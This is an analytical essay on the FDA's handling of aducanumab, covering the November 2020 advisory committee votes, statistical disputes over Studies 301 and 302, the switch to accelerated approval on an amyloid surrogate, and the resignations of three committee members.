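Testimony like Geri Taylor's is hard to weigh because Alzheimer's disease progresses at very different speeds in different people, and nobody can know how she would have done without the drug. But a faster decline after treatment stops is also what one would expect if the drug worked. Emerson suggested testing such accounts with a randomized withdrawal trial, in which everyone starts on the drug. The patients who tolerate it and seem to benefit are then randomly assigned to continue or switch to placebo. If the placebo group declines faster, the drug was helping. Patients might accept this design more readily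 than an ordinary trial because all of them get the drug at first.

### The four votes

The FDA (2021) recorded the official tallies in the summary review that accompanied its approval of the drug.

| What the FDA asked | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, "viewed independently and without regard for Study 301", provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103 provide supportive evidence that it works? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
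| Has Biogen presented strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given the exploratory analyses, Study 103 and the biological evidence, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The phrase "without regard for Study 301" caused the most trouble. Oakes (2020) reported that day, in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, that Gold, the industry representative and the one member whose role was to speak for drug companies, took "particular issue" with the question because the two trials had the same design and entry criteria.

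The FDA may have asked about Study 302 in isolation to find out exactly what the committee objected to. If members had called the study strong on its own but declined to rely on it because of Study 301, the agency would have known that Study 301 was the problem. But the first question may not have a sensible answer. How impressive a p-value of 0.012 is depends partly on how many trials the company ran, so a member who ignores Study 301 is also ignoring information needed to interpret the p-value.

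The eight no votes are therefore ambiguous. Some members may have thought Study 302 was weak in itself, while others may have refused to set Study 301 aside. Kevin Krudys, the FDA's clinical reviewer, leaned toward the second explanation. He wrote afterwards that members had concluded they could not judge Study 302 independently, but that they also doubted whether its effect was large enough to matter to patients.

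The wording of the final question also should have made it easier to vote yes. The FDA asked members to answer it "in light of the understanding provided by the exploratory analyses", which assumes that those analyses had provided some. It told them to take into account evidence of an effect on the disease's biology, right after six of them had declined to call that evidence strong. And it asked only whether relying on Study 302 was "reasonable", which is a fairly low standard. Nobody voted yes, and the slanted wording makes that result more convincing than the same tally on a neutral question would have been.

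Members could also press an "Uncertain" button on every question, an option Oakes called novel. This option mattered most in the third vote, which was about the biology of the disease broadly. The discussion before it covered tau and other signs of nerve damage, though Fox Business' *Biogen's Alzheimer's drug hits detour and puts FDA approval in doubt* described the vote as being about whether aducanumab affects plaque. According to Krudys, the committee mostly agreed that the drug affected plaque, so at least some of the six uncertain members were probably unsure about its other effects.

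The vote on Study 103 depended partly on the first vote. Kesselheim said that since Study 302 had not convinced him, he had trouble seeing what Study 103 could support. Others objected that Study 103 was too small or that Biogen had not designed it to measure effectiveness.

### No vote on approval

The FDA did not ask the committee whether it should approve aducanumab, nor did it ask for a vote on the drug's safety or on whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Many reports nonetheless described a vote on approval. NeurologyLive wrote that the committee "voted not to recommend regulatory approval", and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* (2020) made the same error in its headline, although its text described the questions correctly. Alzforum reported a unanimous vote against approval, which also overlooked the member who voted "uncertain".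 Even Emerson, who was at the meeting, later summarized the result in his teaching slides as no votes for approval, ten against and one abstention.

Other accounts were more careful. Marchione and Perrone (2020) reported for the Associated Press that the panel had concluded there was not enough evidence that the drug slowed the disease. Biogen's *Update on FDA Advisory Committee’s Meeting on Aducanumab in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2020) quoted the voting questions alongside the tallies.

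It is reasonable to say that the advisory committee voted against traditional approval. Biogen's case for traditional approval rested on Study 302, and nothing else in the application could replace that trial as the primary evidence. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees were accurate when they said that no member "voted to recommend traditional approval", although the FDA's questions did not ask directly about approval. Saying that the advisory committee voted against accelerated approval is misleading, because it had not voted on whether the drug's effect on plaque was reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

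### Picking the trial that worked

Emerson objected mainly that Biogen and the Office of Neuroscience had chosen their primary evidence after seeing which trial succeeded. He compared them to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Alexander likewise said that Study 302 could not be considered in isolation.

If a drug does nothing, a single trial will produce a result as favorable as Study 302's about 1 time in 170, and the better of two trials will do so about 1 time in 84. Correcting for the choice of the better trial therefore raises Study 302's two-sided p-value from 0.012 to about 0.024. *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong* (Emerson, 2022) gave a corrected figure of at least 0.02 and noted that the FDA had historically wanted a p-value below 0.01 when a company relied on one trial. Study 302's p-value was above that threshold even before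 the correction.

Even this correction favors the drug, because it counts Study 301 as an attempt but ignores its result. The average of the two high-dose results, weighted by each trial's precision, is a benefit of about 0.18 points on the CDR-SB (p ≈ 0.1), less than half the effect in Study 302. This calculation is crude and assumes that the two trials tested the same treatment, which Biogen disputed, but it is a better starting point than either trial alone.

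Alzforum also reported Emerson's claim that, if the drug did not work, there was a 40% chance of two identical trials disagreeing this much, with one showing an apparent benefit. That number looks too high. The two high-dose results differ by 0.42 points, and going by their confidence intervals, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1 time in 20. Emerson may have been using a looser definition of disagreement. But a gap this large would be just as unlikely if the drug worked equally well in both trials, so the disagreement by itself is no evidence that the drug works. It does give some reason to look for a difference between the trials.

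The Office of Neuroscience answered that Study 302's results were too consistent to be due to chance. It said that the clinical measures, including a fifth that tracks psychiatric symptoms, agreed with one another and provided largely independent support because they are only modestly correlated. But all the measures came from the same patients. The committee was not persuaded. FDA reviewers returned to the point after the meeting, in what Pink Sheet's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* described as an extensive effort to counter the panel's criticisms.

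### Explaining the trial that failed

The second objection was to the post hoc analyses, which Biogen and the FDA had devised after seeing the data to explain the results of Study 301. They offered two main explanations, and Alexander complained of an "extraordinary amount of explaining".

One explanation for the high-dose result in Study 301 was that some patients' disease progressed unusually fast. Krudys counted patients who worsened by at least 8 points on the CDR-SB over 78 weeks, four times the expected average. Every group in the two trials had four or five such patients except the high-dose group in Study 301, which had nine. When he removed all of them from the analysis, the high-dose result in Study 301 went from 2% worse than placebo to 6% better.

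Alexander replied that these were a few people in a group of hundreds, and said, "I just don't see it." The FDA's numbers mostly support his view. With the fast progressors removed, the benefit is still 6% in one trial and 22% in the other, so most of the gap remains, although two of the secondary measures moved closer to the Study 302 results. Removing patients because they did badly is also risky, since decline is the outcome the trial was meant to measure. Krudys looked for signs that the drug had caused the fast decline and found none, but he found no other individual explanation for it either.

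The other explanation was dose. Krudys compared patients who could have received all 14 doses at 10 milligrams per kilogram, meaning noncarriers of APOE ε4 and carriers who had enrolled after the 2017 amendment. Their results were similar and favorable in both trials. This comparison groups patients only by facts fixed before treatment starts, rather than by the doses they actually received.

The dose explanation has trouble accounting for the patients it leaves out, however. If everyone with a chance at full dosing did well in Study 301 and the high-dose group as a whole did slightly worse than placebo, then the remaining patients, carriers who had enrolled early, must have done clearly worse than placebo. Too low a dose could explain why they did not benefit, but it cannot easily explain why they did worse than people who received no drug. Their original target was 6 milligrams per kilogram,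 twice what carriers in the low-dose group received, yet the low-dose group did slightly better than placebo. Emerson made the related point that the dose explanation could not account for the missing dose response within Study 301.

The Office of Neuroscience eventually called lower exposure a "small but contributing factor". The FDA's clinical pharmacologists, who supported approval, went further, saying the high-dose result in Study 301 was probably a chance finding driven by the patients from before the amendment. That may be right, but if chance can explain the unfavorable result in Study 301, it is hard to rule out as an explanation for the favorable result in Study 302. The pharmacologists tried to rule it out with simulations in which a false positive in Study 302 was very unlikely, but Emerson objected that they had not modeled how the favorable data were selected.

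Massie had offered his own post hoc explanation, that Study 302 succeeded because its placebo group did unusually badly after the amendment. Members found this troubling. Craig Mallinckrodt of Biogen disputed it in the question session, but the discussion ran out of time. The FDA's summary review gives a fuller reply. Placebo patients declined by 1.74 points in Study 302 and 1.56 in Study 301, both in line with other trials. On one secondary measure, the placebo group declined less in Study 302 than in Study 301, and the drug still outperformed placebo. This is a decent argument that bad luck in the placebo group does not fully explain the result, but it only partly answers Massie's point, which was about the change within Study 302 rather than the difference between the trials.

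The subgroup results were probably too erratic to help either side's case much. The Office of Neuroscience had cited consistency across subgroups as a strength of Study 302, but Massie's breakdown showed the benefit concentrated in people over 70, men and patients who already had mild dementia. Most researchers expected earlier treatment to work better. Participants in Spain and Japan seemed to benefit a great deal, and those in several other countries not at all. Emerson thought it was critical to find out who benefited before deciding whom the drug was for. Much of the variation between subgroups is probably noise, because Study 301 also had large differences between countries, but not in the same countries.

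### Patients who could guess their treatment

Thambisetty called it a "huge concern" that side effects could have revealed who was on the drug. Scans showed brain swelling in 35% of patients treated at 10 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 3% on placebo. The swelling was about twice as common in APOE ε4 carriers as in noncarriers, and carriers were also the patients who seemed to benefit in Study 302.

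Biogen and the Office of Neuroscience answered with the analysis that left out scores recorded after ARIA. This raised the benefit in the FDA's figures from 22% to 33%. But the exclusion removed about 40% of the observations in the high-dose group, and ARIA was much rarer on placebo, so the increase is itself a sign of the imbalance Massie had objected to.

The office had a stronger argument: ARIA was about as common and as severe in Study 301, where the high-dose group did no better than placebo. If guessing had produced the benefit in Study 302, it should have produced one in Study 301 too. This suggests that guessing alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may have affected the scores. Of the committee's main objections, this one seems the weakest.

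Members also asked whether the benefit was worth having. Thambisetty and others stressed that it was small for a drug with frequent side effects and a high expected cost. The Office of Neuroscience noted that the secondary measures covered things patients said they cared about, such as staying independent. Neither side had the data to settle this, and the committee could answer the four questions without doing so.

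### Whether the format swayed the panel

The tone of the meeting was unusually harsh. BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer’s candidate* (2020) reported that the advisers had "lambasted the agency for bias". Emerson called the FDA's presentation "terrifically one-sided" and criticized the agency for not letting its statistician present. Members complained that the FDA and Biogen had "talked down the clock" instead of answering their questions, and some said the joint briefing document made it hard to tell the agency's views from the company's.

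Pink Sheet argued that the online format was partly to blame. The meeting had no video, so members could not see one another, the FDA's staff or the patients. Robert Temple, a senior official in the FDA's drug center, had said two weeks earlier that he worried about virtual meetings because people talk less and give each other fewer ideas. At the 6 November meeting, Emerson and Alexander dominated the discussion. Pink Sheet thought members would have been less scathing if they had sat at the same table as the FDA's staff, and would have found it harder to tell patients face to face that the improvement they saw was not real.

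The article also blamed the FDA's handling of its internal dispute. At a normal meeting, it said, Massie would have presented in the morning, and Dunn could then have explained how he had weighed the two views. Instead, members had a critical internal review and a presentation that sounded to them almost like an attempt to obscure it. That would make most people suspicious, and may well have hardened some votes.

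This is a plausible explanation of the tone but a less convincing one of the result, and Pink Sheet conceded that the committee could have sided with Massie in any format. Five months later, with no meeting to influence them, Alexander, Emerson and Kesselheim repeated their case in *JAMA*. Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab* reported that Thambisetty described a "clear consensus" at the meeting and that Perlmutter agreed with the *JAMA* article. Of 21 Alzheimer's researchers outside the meeting whom Alzforum asked, 18 wanted more data before any approval and two were unsure. They were not a random sample, and some had surely followed the meeting, but they had not become annoyed with the FDA during a day on the conference line.

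It also seems odd to count the dispute among FDA staff as a distortion. Massie's review was evidence about the drug, and the committee's job was to weigh it. A live presentation might have given the Office of Neuroscience a better chance to answer him, for instance on the placebo group, where time ran out, but it would also have let him reply.

### What Dunn said about amyloid

Dunn told the committee, "We're not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy." Emerson quotes the remark in his slides, where Dunn appears to be answering the second part of a question. Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm Approval Firestorm Raises Question* also reports that the agency "expressly disavowed" the surrogate route at the meeting.

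The remark is consistent with the written questions, which the FDA introduced by saying that an effect on an objective measure such as a brain scan "may complement a clinical endpoint". The agency was offering the plaque results as support for the clinical results of Study 302, and committee members had no reason to treat them as a possible basis for approval.

Members still expressed doubts about amyloid. Krudys wrote that they mostly accepted the effect on plaque but "were skeptical that this effect was related with changes on clinical endpoints". Massie had argued that patients who lost more plaque did not reliably decline less, and that the high-dose group in Study 301 had lost a great deal of plaque but done no better than the placebo group. These comments are the closest record of the committee's view of amyloid as a surrogate, and they are unfavorable. They are also limited, because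 Dunn had told the members that the question was not under consideration, and they had many others to discuss in a six-hour meeting.

On the day of the approval, Dunn wrote to Fountain, the committee's chair, to explain the decision. *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (Dunn, 2021) describes accelerated approval as "not directly discussed" in November, because the committee had concentrated on whether the drug helped patients. This is true but omits Dunn's statement to the committee that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way.

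## The switch to accelerated approval, November 2020 to June 2021

For five months after the committee's vote, the FDA continued to consider aducanumab for traditional approval. It began considering accelerated approval only in April 2021, after its own senior officials had also found the evidence of clinical benefit too weak. It decided to use that pathway in less than three weeks, without consulting the advisory committee again.

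### The policy council, 31 March and 7 April

Early in 2021 the FDA postponed its decision by three months, to June, to consider new analyses it had requested from Biogen. According to Alzforum, the committee's members never saw these analyses. On 30 March three members, Caleb Alexander, Scott Emerson and Aaron Kesselheim, wrote in *JAMA* that there was "no persuasive evidence to support approval of aducanumab at this time". They argued that post hoc analyses can suggest what to test in the next trial but should not be the basis for approval. Their statement applied to every kind of approval, but the arguments Alzforum summarized were all about the clinical results. They had little reason to argue about using amyloid as a surrogate, since Billy Dunn had told them in November that the FDA was not doing so.

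The next day, 31 March, the FDA's policy council met to discuss the drug, and it met again on 7 April. The council is a group of senior officials from the agency's drug center who advise on difficult decisions. Its 15 members included Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the drug center, and Peter Stein, who ran the Office of New Drugs. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees later released the minutes. FDA staff asked the council whether to grant aducanumab traditional approval based on the evidence of effectiveness from its three trials.

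Kevin Krudys presented the clinical team's favorable view. Staff from the Office of Clinical Pharmacology, who study how a drug's effects vary with dose, supported him with simulations in which a false positive was very unlikely.

The statisticians answered that the simulations greatly understated the risk of a false positive. The pharmacologists had decided how much weight to give the secondary measures after seeing the results, and adding measures to such a calculation can shrink the p-value even if the drug barely affects them. The pharmacologists had also left out several combinations of results that should have counted as false positives. The statisticians also had a new argument against the explanation that Study 301 failed because patients got too little of the drug. If that were right, the high dose should have done better than the low dose in both studies among patients enrolled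 after the 2017 amendment. Instead, the low dose did better in Study 302, and the two did about equally well in Study 301.

The council agreed that Study 302 was positive and that Study 301 had failed. Members disagreed about how far the two conflicted, but they did not think Study 302 was robust enough to support approval on its own, especially since a trial of the same design had failed. Some were willing to count Study 103 as support. One objected that treating such an early trial as confirmatory evidence would amount to rewriting the standard. Another thought Biogen had met the standard for traditional approval, but most disagreed, and most recommended a third trial.

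One member argued that approving a useless drug would be worse than rejecting a useful one in this case, because millions of people might take it and ARIA would harm some of them. This judgment depended on values as well as evidence, and other officials soon made the opposite one.

The council's conclusions were close to those of the November committee, which makes it harder to blame the committee's vote on irritation with the online format or the joint briefing document. The council's members were FDA insiders and heard the clinical team and the statisticians present in the same meeting. But they knew how the outside experts had voted, so their view was not fully independent.

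Near the end of the meeting, one senior leader, unnamed in the minutes, suggested accelerated approval. The leader argued that the disease was irreversible, that patients were willing to accept some uncertainty, and that the approach had worked well in cancer medicine. The council did not discuss the suggestion, because nobody had presented accelerated approval as an option.

After the FDA released its first documents, the Advisory Board (2021), a health care research company, wrote that the council had found the effect on plaque reasonably likely to predict a benefit and had concluded that this supported accelerated approval. The minutes, which became public 18 months later, contradict that account. But they give no vote count, seldom attribute a remark to anyone, and are not quite neutral, because whoever wrote them described the statisticians' analysis of the patients with unusually fast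 decline as selective.

### From the April briefing to approval

FDA officials told the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees that serious discussion of accelerated approval began in the Office of New Drugs sometime after the council's meeting on 7 April. Cavazzoni then asked for a decision briefing, which took place on 26 April. The Office of New Drugs and the Office of Neuroscience recommended accelerated approval. Cavazzoni agreed, as did Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's center for vaccines and other biological products, and Richard Pazdur, who ran its cancer center. The directors of the Offices of Clinical Pharmacology and Medical Policy also supported it.

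Sylva Collins, the director of the Office of Biostatistics, dissented on the grounds that "there is insufficient evidence to support accelerated approval or any other type of approval." The Advisory Board counted seven senior officials at the briefing, including one who abstained, so the tally was apparently five in favor, one against and one abstention.

The medical policy director's support is a little awkward because the director's office was then reviewing the agency's dealings with Biogen. The office was not a disinterested judge, though it was not simply protecting the decision, since its review criticized the joint briefing document.

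On 28 April FDA officials told Biogen that they were considering accelerated approval, and the agency granted it on 7 June. Under the label, the drug was for Alzheimer's disease, with no limit on stage, although the trials had enrolled people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. The FDA told the House staff that there was no reason to think the drug would bind to amyloid only in the early stages. That makes some sense if clearing plaque is the basis for approval, but as Emerson pointed out, the label did not restrict the drug to patients with confirmed plaque. The FDA narrowed the label to the early stages a month after approval. It gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish a confirmatory trial and until February 2030 to report on it.

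In an interview for Reuters' *FDA documents show struggle over approval of new Alzheimer's drug from Biogen*, FDA officials called the November vote a "reset point" that had led them to consider accelerated approval. Cavazzoni said that the committee's comments had shaped their discussions over almost seven months. The dates fit this account only loosely. Nearly five months after the vote, the agency was still asking its policy council about traditional approval, and by its own leaders' account it changed course only after the council responded unfavorably. The vote may well have been the reason the drug went to the council at all, but it did not by itself persuade the FDA to give up on traditional approval.

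### Who supported approval, and who did not

On 22 June the FDA released the main decision memoranda: a summary review from the Office of Neuroscience and two concurring memoranda, one by Stein and one by Cavazzoni, according to The Hospitalist. They show that the agency's staff had divided three ways. Two review teams thought the drug qualified for traditional approval, according to MM+M, a medical marketing publication. The officials in charge favored accelerated approval. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Aduhelm’s journey to approval was riddled with objections* that Collins and several colleagues had recommended against approving the drug.

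BioPharma Dive called accelerated approval a middle path between people who wanted full approval and people who wanted none. Officials denied that they had merely fallen back on it. In Pink Sheet's *Aduhelm’s ‘Complex’ Circumstances Drove Extensive In-House Advice Process Before Accelerated Approval*, they said the route "fit like a glove". Cavazzoni said she had sought advice very widely inside the agency, and that everyone except the biostatisticians who reviewed the data generally agreed the FDA was on solid ground.

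That exception is large because whether a change in plaque predicts a change in patients is largely a statistical question, and it was the job of the FDA's biostatisticians to answer it. The advice was also narrower than Cavazzoni's description suggests. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found that the FDA had not consulted any outside advisory body or internal expert group about accelerated approval.

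Stein made the most direct case for the decision. He agreed that the evidence did not meet the standard for traditional approval, but he thought the results strongly suggested that the drug might help. He argued that if the FDA waited several years for another trial, patients could permanently lose neurons and memory. He admitted that this was not a typical use of accelerated approval. A drug's benefit is usually uncertain because the trials that measure it are still running, but Biogen had already run two large trials of aducanumab that measured patients' decline, and they had not shown clearly whether the drug helped.

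Officials who wanted to use plaque to predict a benefit had to combine that prediction with one favorable trial and one unfavorable one. The law does not forbid this, but in an Office of Neuroscience document, which the Advisory Board cited from press reports, FDA staff worried that ineffective drugs might win approval with the same kind of support.

Some FDA reviewers did not accept the committee's criticisms, even though the agency had accepted its conclusion about traditional approval. They defended Study 302 and also cited results from two other antibodies that the FDA had not yet approved, which Pink Sheet called unusual. These were Eli Lilly's donanemab and BAN2401, now called lecanemab, which Biogen was developing with the Japanese company Eisai. Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* quoted the statement in a nearly 400-page clinical review that Study 302 "provides the primary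 evidence of effectiveness". No committee member had voted yes when the FDA asked whether it was reasonable to treat the trial that way.

The FDA was more cautious in its summary review, acknowledging that Study 301's failure "clearly introduces residual uncertainty" that would not have existed if the two trials had agreed.

### How the FDA reasoned from plaque to approval

Dunn briefly explained the reasoning in his memorandum to Nathan Fountain, the committee's chair, on the day of the approval. He attributed the committee's vote largely to the conflicting results of the two big trials. He wrote that the FDA had considered this uncertainty, looked again at accelerated approval and concluded that aducanumab met the requirements. But he gave Fountain no evidence that clearing plaque was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. He mentioned that the agency had considered a wide range of internal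 views but did not say that its chief biostatistician opposed any approval.

Dunn, Stein and Cavazzoni (2021), in *Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer Disease*, gave a fuller version five weeks later. Their argument has four steps:

1. Alzheimer's is a serious disease, and the existing drugs only relieve symptoms.
2. Aducanumab clears amyloid plaque, as all three trials showed.
3. Clearing plaque is reasonably likely to predict slower mental decline.
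4. The FDA can therefore approve the drug now and require Biogen to confirm the benefit in another trial.

Hardly anyone disputed the first two steps, and the last follows if the third is right and the risks are acceptable. Dunn and colleagues thought the risks were acceptable. In the large trials, ARIA had occurred in 41% of patients on aducanumab and 10% on placebo, but about three-quarters of cases caused no symptoms. They added that many patients had told the FDA they would accept some uncertainty for earlier access.

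Dunn and colleagues drew their evidence for the third step partly from aducanumab itself, because groups of patients who lost more plaque generally declined less. They also cited a similar pattern among other antibodies. Many earlier drugs aimed at amyloid had failed, but the failed antibodies they discussed had removed little or no plaque, so those failures did not show that removing a lot of it was useless.

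This last point is a good one, but if only antibodies that clear a lot of plaque count, the supporting evidence comes from only a few drugs. The FDA told the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees that it had relied on the aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab development programs. The lecanemab and donanemab results came from mid-stage trials. Aducanumab's benefit was in dispute, so it is partly circular to use its clinical results to validate the surrogate and then use the surrogate to predict its clinical benefit.

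At the policy council, the statisticians had also repeated Massie's point that patients who lost more plaque did not reliably decline less. They said they could not rule out that the change in plaque explained none of the high dose's apparent benefit in Study 302. Across trials, the link between plaque loss and slower decline was limited and depended heavily on Study 103, the smallest trial and the weakest in design.

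The pharmacologists replied that comparing individual patients can mislead. If clearing plaque slowed decline by a third of a point on average, while patients' scores also moved by several points for unrelated reasons, the patients who lost the most plaque would not reliably do best. The relationship could still be clear in the averages of large groups. This seems right, so the weak correlation among individuals is not strong evidence against the surrogate. But there were only a few groups to compare, and they differed in other ways besides plaque.

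Study 301's high-dose group is the hardest of those groups to explain. Its patients lost about five-sixths as much plaque as the high-dose patients in Study 302. If benefit were proportional to plaque removed, and Study 302's result were exactly right, they would have declined about 0.33 points less than the placebo group on the CDR-SB. They declined 0.03 points more, and the largest benefit within the 95% confidence interval was 0.26 points. The two results are therefore hard to reconcile under the simplest version of the FDA's theory. They are easier to reconcile if the true benefit was smaller than Study 302 suggested, or if the benefit takes longer to appear than the trials lasted. Neither possibility rules out plaque as a surrogate, but a smaller benefit would make the drug's risks harder to justify.

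In Emerson's slides, an early screening trial designed to pass 10% of ineffective drugs would pass 19% if the surrogate misled one time in ten, and 27% if it misled one time in five. These figures are about screening drugs for further study, not approving them, and nobody knew how often plaque would mislead. A further trial can catch ineffective drugs that pass a screen, but under accelerated approval patients are already taking the drug while that trial runs.

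In its February 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's disease, the FDA had also taken the opposite position, writing that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on markers such as amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It applied the same test in 2021. Axios' *Top FDA officials thought scant evidence was enough to approve Alzheimer's drug* (2021) pointed out the contradiction when the memoranda came out. The FDA was free to change its position, and there was new evidence. Lilly had announced favorable donanemab results in January 2021 and published them in March, and Eisai and Biogen published their lecanemab trial in full in April. But the FDA had not revised the guidance before the approval, and the guidance was still in force when the House staff reported in December 2022.

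BioCentury's *FDA's rationale for amyloid surrogate endpoint sure to spark controversy* (2021) criticized "logic jumps" in the review documents. The biggest jump seems to be from calling a link plausible, with some support, to calling it reasonably likely. No formula separates the two, and the FDA had conceded when it created accelerated approval that the distinction was a matter of judgment. Larger trials of plaque removal came later, but the question in 2021 was what the existing evidence justified.

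### Did the FDA overrule the committee?

Dunn and colleagues at the FDA wrote that the agency had agreed with the committee that the trials did not convincingly demonstrate a clinical benefit on their own. Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, stressed in Pink Sheet's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To ‘Process Problems’* that the committee had not voted on accelerated approval. No law required the FDA to ask the committee about it. Accelerated approval had been one of the agency's five options since June 2019, so the idea was not new in April 2021.

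The first two points are correct, so the vote and the approval do not formally conflict. The third shows that officials did not invent the accelerated route to rescue the application, but it helps the FDA less than it seems to, because it also means that they could have asked the committee about that route in November 2020. Instead, Dunn ruled it out at the meeting. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, noted his remark in its report on the day of the approval.

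Critics can reasonably reply that the FDA asked the committee whether the trials showed clinical benefit, then based its approval on a question it had not put to the committee: whether reducing amyloid was reasonably likely to predict that benefit. The use of amyloid as a surrogate was at least as contested as Study 302, and the agency's own published guidance was against it.

The two sides' positions are easier to compare question by question.

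| Question | The November committee | FDA leaders, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the trials establish that the drug slows decline? | No: none of the 11 would rely on Study 302 as primary evidence | No |
| Does the drug clear plaque? | Mostly yes in discussion, with no separate vote | Yes |
| How strong is Study 302? | Eight of 11 would not call it strong evidence | Strongly suggestive of a benefit |
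| Is clearing plaque reasonably likely to predict a benefit? | Not asked, though members' comments were skeptical | Yes |
| Should the FDA approve the drug? | Not asked | Yes, by the accelerated route |

The FDA came closest to overruling the committee on Study 302. Its leaders based the approval on clinical results as well as plaque reduction. Stein's memorandum and the July article both described the clinical results as strongly suggesting a benefit, and the July article relied mostly on Study 302 for this. Most of the committee had declined to give that trial so much credit. The votes don't prove that the FDA overruled the committee, because a trial can be suggestive without being strong evidence, and some members may have voted no only because they refused to set Study 301 aside. But the FDA's case for accelerated approval did depend on a more favorable reading of the old evidence than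 the committee seems to have had.

The FDA followed the committee on traditional approval, so "overruled" is too strong for the decision as a whole. But saying that the agency "answered a different question" is too generous, because it then granted accelerated approval without asking the committee about that pathway, relying partly on a trial that the members distrusted.

### What the vote on biology can support

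The committee voted on whether Biogen had presented strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of Alzheimer's disease. Five members voted yes, six were uncertain and nobody voted no, so either side could try to use the result.

The vote gives some support to the FDA's claim that aducanumab affects the disease process. The vote and the discussion, in which members mostly accepted the drug's effect on plaque, suggest that the committee would not have objected much to the second step of the agency's argument. The five yes votes do not show support for the third step, using amyloid as a surrogate, because a member could be sure that the drug cleared plaque, and even that plaque was part of the disease, while doubting that clearing it would help anyone whose brain was already damaged.

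The six "uncertain" votes don't show that members rejected plaque as a surrogate, because someone who thought it was an excellent one could have voted "uncertain" over the thin data on tau. Critics have better evidence in the skeptical comments that members made about amyloid in passing.

If the FDA had asked the committee about the surrogate, a majority would probably have rejected it. The members who spoke most had been hostile to the whole application, and the statisticians' findings about plaque would have given them more grounds to object. This is a guess, though, because the donanemab results were new and favorable, and a few members might have accepted weaker evidence about patients' outcomes if another trial was going to follow.

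### Whether the committee could have met again

The FDA had time for a second advisory committee meeting, though not much. It told Biogen about the switch to accelerated approval 40 days before the decision deadline, and the rules require only 15 days' notice of a meeting. Preparing briefing papers and checking members for conflicts of interest would have been difficult in that time, and the agency might have had to miss its deadline. But it had already postponed the decision once to consider Biogen's additional analyses.

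Stein's argument about irreversible decline is a weak reason not to hold a second committee meeting. He was comparing immediate approval with a wait of several years for another trial, whereas a meeting might have delayed the decision by weeks or a few months. That delay would have mattered to patients if the drug worked, but it was short compared with the eight years the FDA gave Biogen to find out whether it did.

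A second meeting would also have been useful, whatever the vote. The statisticians and pharmacologists could have argued in public about individual patients and group averages, and members could have asked why the label covered every stage of the disease or why the confirmatory trial would take until 2029. The FDA could still have approved the drug afterwards. In 2022 it called a second meeting to consider additional information on another neurological drug, Amylyx's treatment for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Pink Sheet suggested that the agency's failure to reconvene the committee for aducanumab may have influenced its decision to do so for Amylyx's drug.

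## The three resignations and the FDA's reply, June to August 2021

Joel Perlmutter resigned from the advisory committee because the FDA had approved aducanumab without consulting the committee again. David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim resigned within three days. The agency defended the approval all summer in briefings, interviews and medical journals. It answered the scientific criticism in some detail but never gave a good public explanation of why it had not asked the committee about amyloid.

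### Who left, and how much of the committee that was

Perlmutter, a neurologist at Washington University in St. Louis, had been on the committee since 2015 and was one of the ten members who voted against relying on Study 302. He told the health news site STAT that he had quit on Monday 7 June, the day of the approval, according to KFF Health News' *Biogen Alzheimer's Drug Approval Prompts FDA Expert To Resign*. Steenhuysen and O'Donnell (2021) of Reuters dated the resignation to Tuesday, when the news came out.

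Knopman, the Mayo Clinic neurologist, resigned on 9 June. He had not voted in November. Press reports agree that he was recused from the meeting but differ on the reason. Bloomberg News' *Harvard expert quits FDA panel as Biogen drug furor grows* attributed the recusal to his public criticism of the trial results, while pharmaphorum's *Double resignation over Aduhelm approval depletes FDA's CNS adcomm* cited his work as an investigator on the trials. That work seems the likelier reason, given the FDA's conflict-of-interest rules.

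Kesselheim, the Harvard physician and lawyer who studies drug approval, sent his resignation letter to Janet Woodcock, the acting commissioner, on Thursday 10 June. He had also joined in 2015, and his term was due to end in early 2023. At the November meeting he had objected that Study 302 stopped early and so amounted to "half, or even at best two-thirds of a study", according to Fierce Biotech's *Harvard's Kesselheim quits AdComm over FDA's Aduhelm approval*.

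The committee lost three of its nine standing voting members, by Fierce Biotech's count. O'Donnell and Roy wrote for Reuters that three of the panel's 11 members had resigned, but those 11 were the group that voted in November, not the standing committee. Only two of them, Perlmutter and Kesselheim, resigned. The resignations left the committee with two of its four neurologists. One was its chair, Nathan Fountain, whose term was due to end early in 2022.

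### What they objected to

Perlmutter objected mainly to the lack of consultation. He said he left "due to this ruling by the FDA without further discussion with our advisory committee", and told Bloomberg News he was "extraordinarily disappointed that our unbiased advisory committee review was not valued". Kesselheim made the same complaint more precisely. In his letter, quoted in The Hill's *Third member of FDA advisory panel resigns over Alzheimer's drug approval*, he wrote that the agency had switched to accelerated approval "at the last minute". The premise that clearing amyloid would help patients, he added, "was specifically excluded from discussion" in November.

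Kesselheim was right about the exclusion, given Billy Dunn's remark in November. His phrase "at the last minute" fairly describes the review, since the FDA decided on accelerated approval six weeks before its deadline, although it had listed that pathway as an option since June 2019.

Knopman wrote to the FDA that the whole saga "made a mockery" of the committee's consultative process and that the approval appeared to "have been foreordained", according to BioSpace's *Aducanumab Saga Continues as FDA Committee Members Resign Over Approval*. He told The Washington Post that he did not "wish to be part of a sham process". Kesselheim wrote in his letter that some of the voting questions seemed "slanted to yield responses that would favor the drug's approval".

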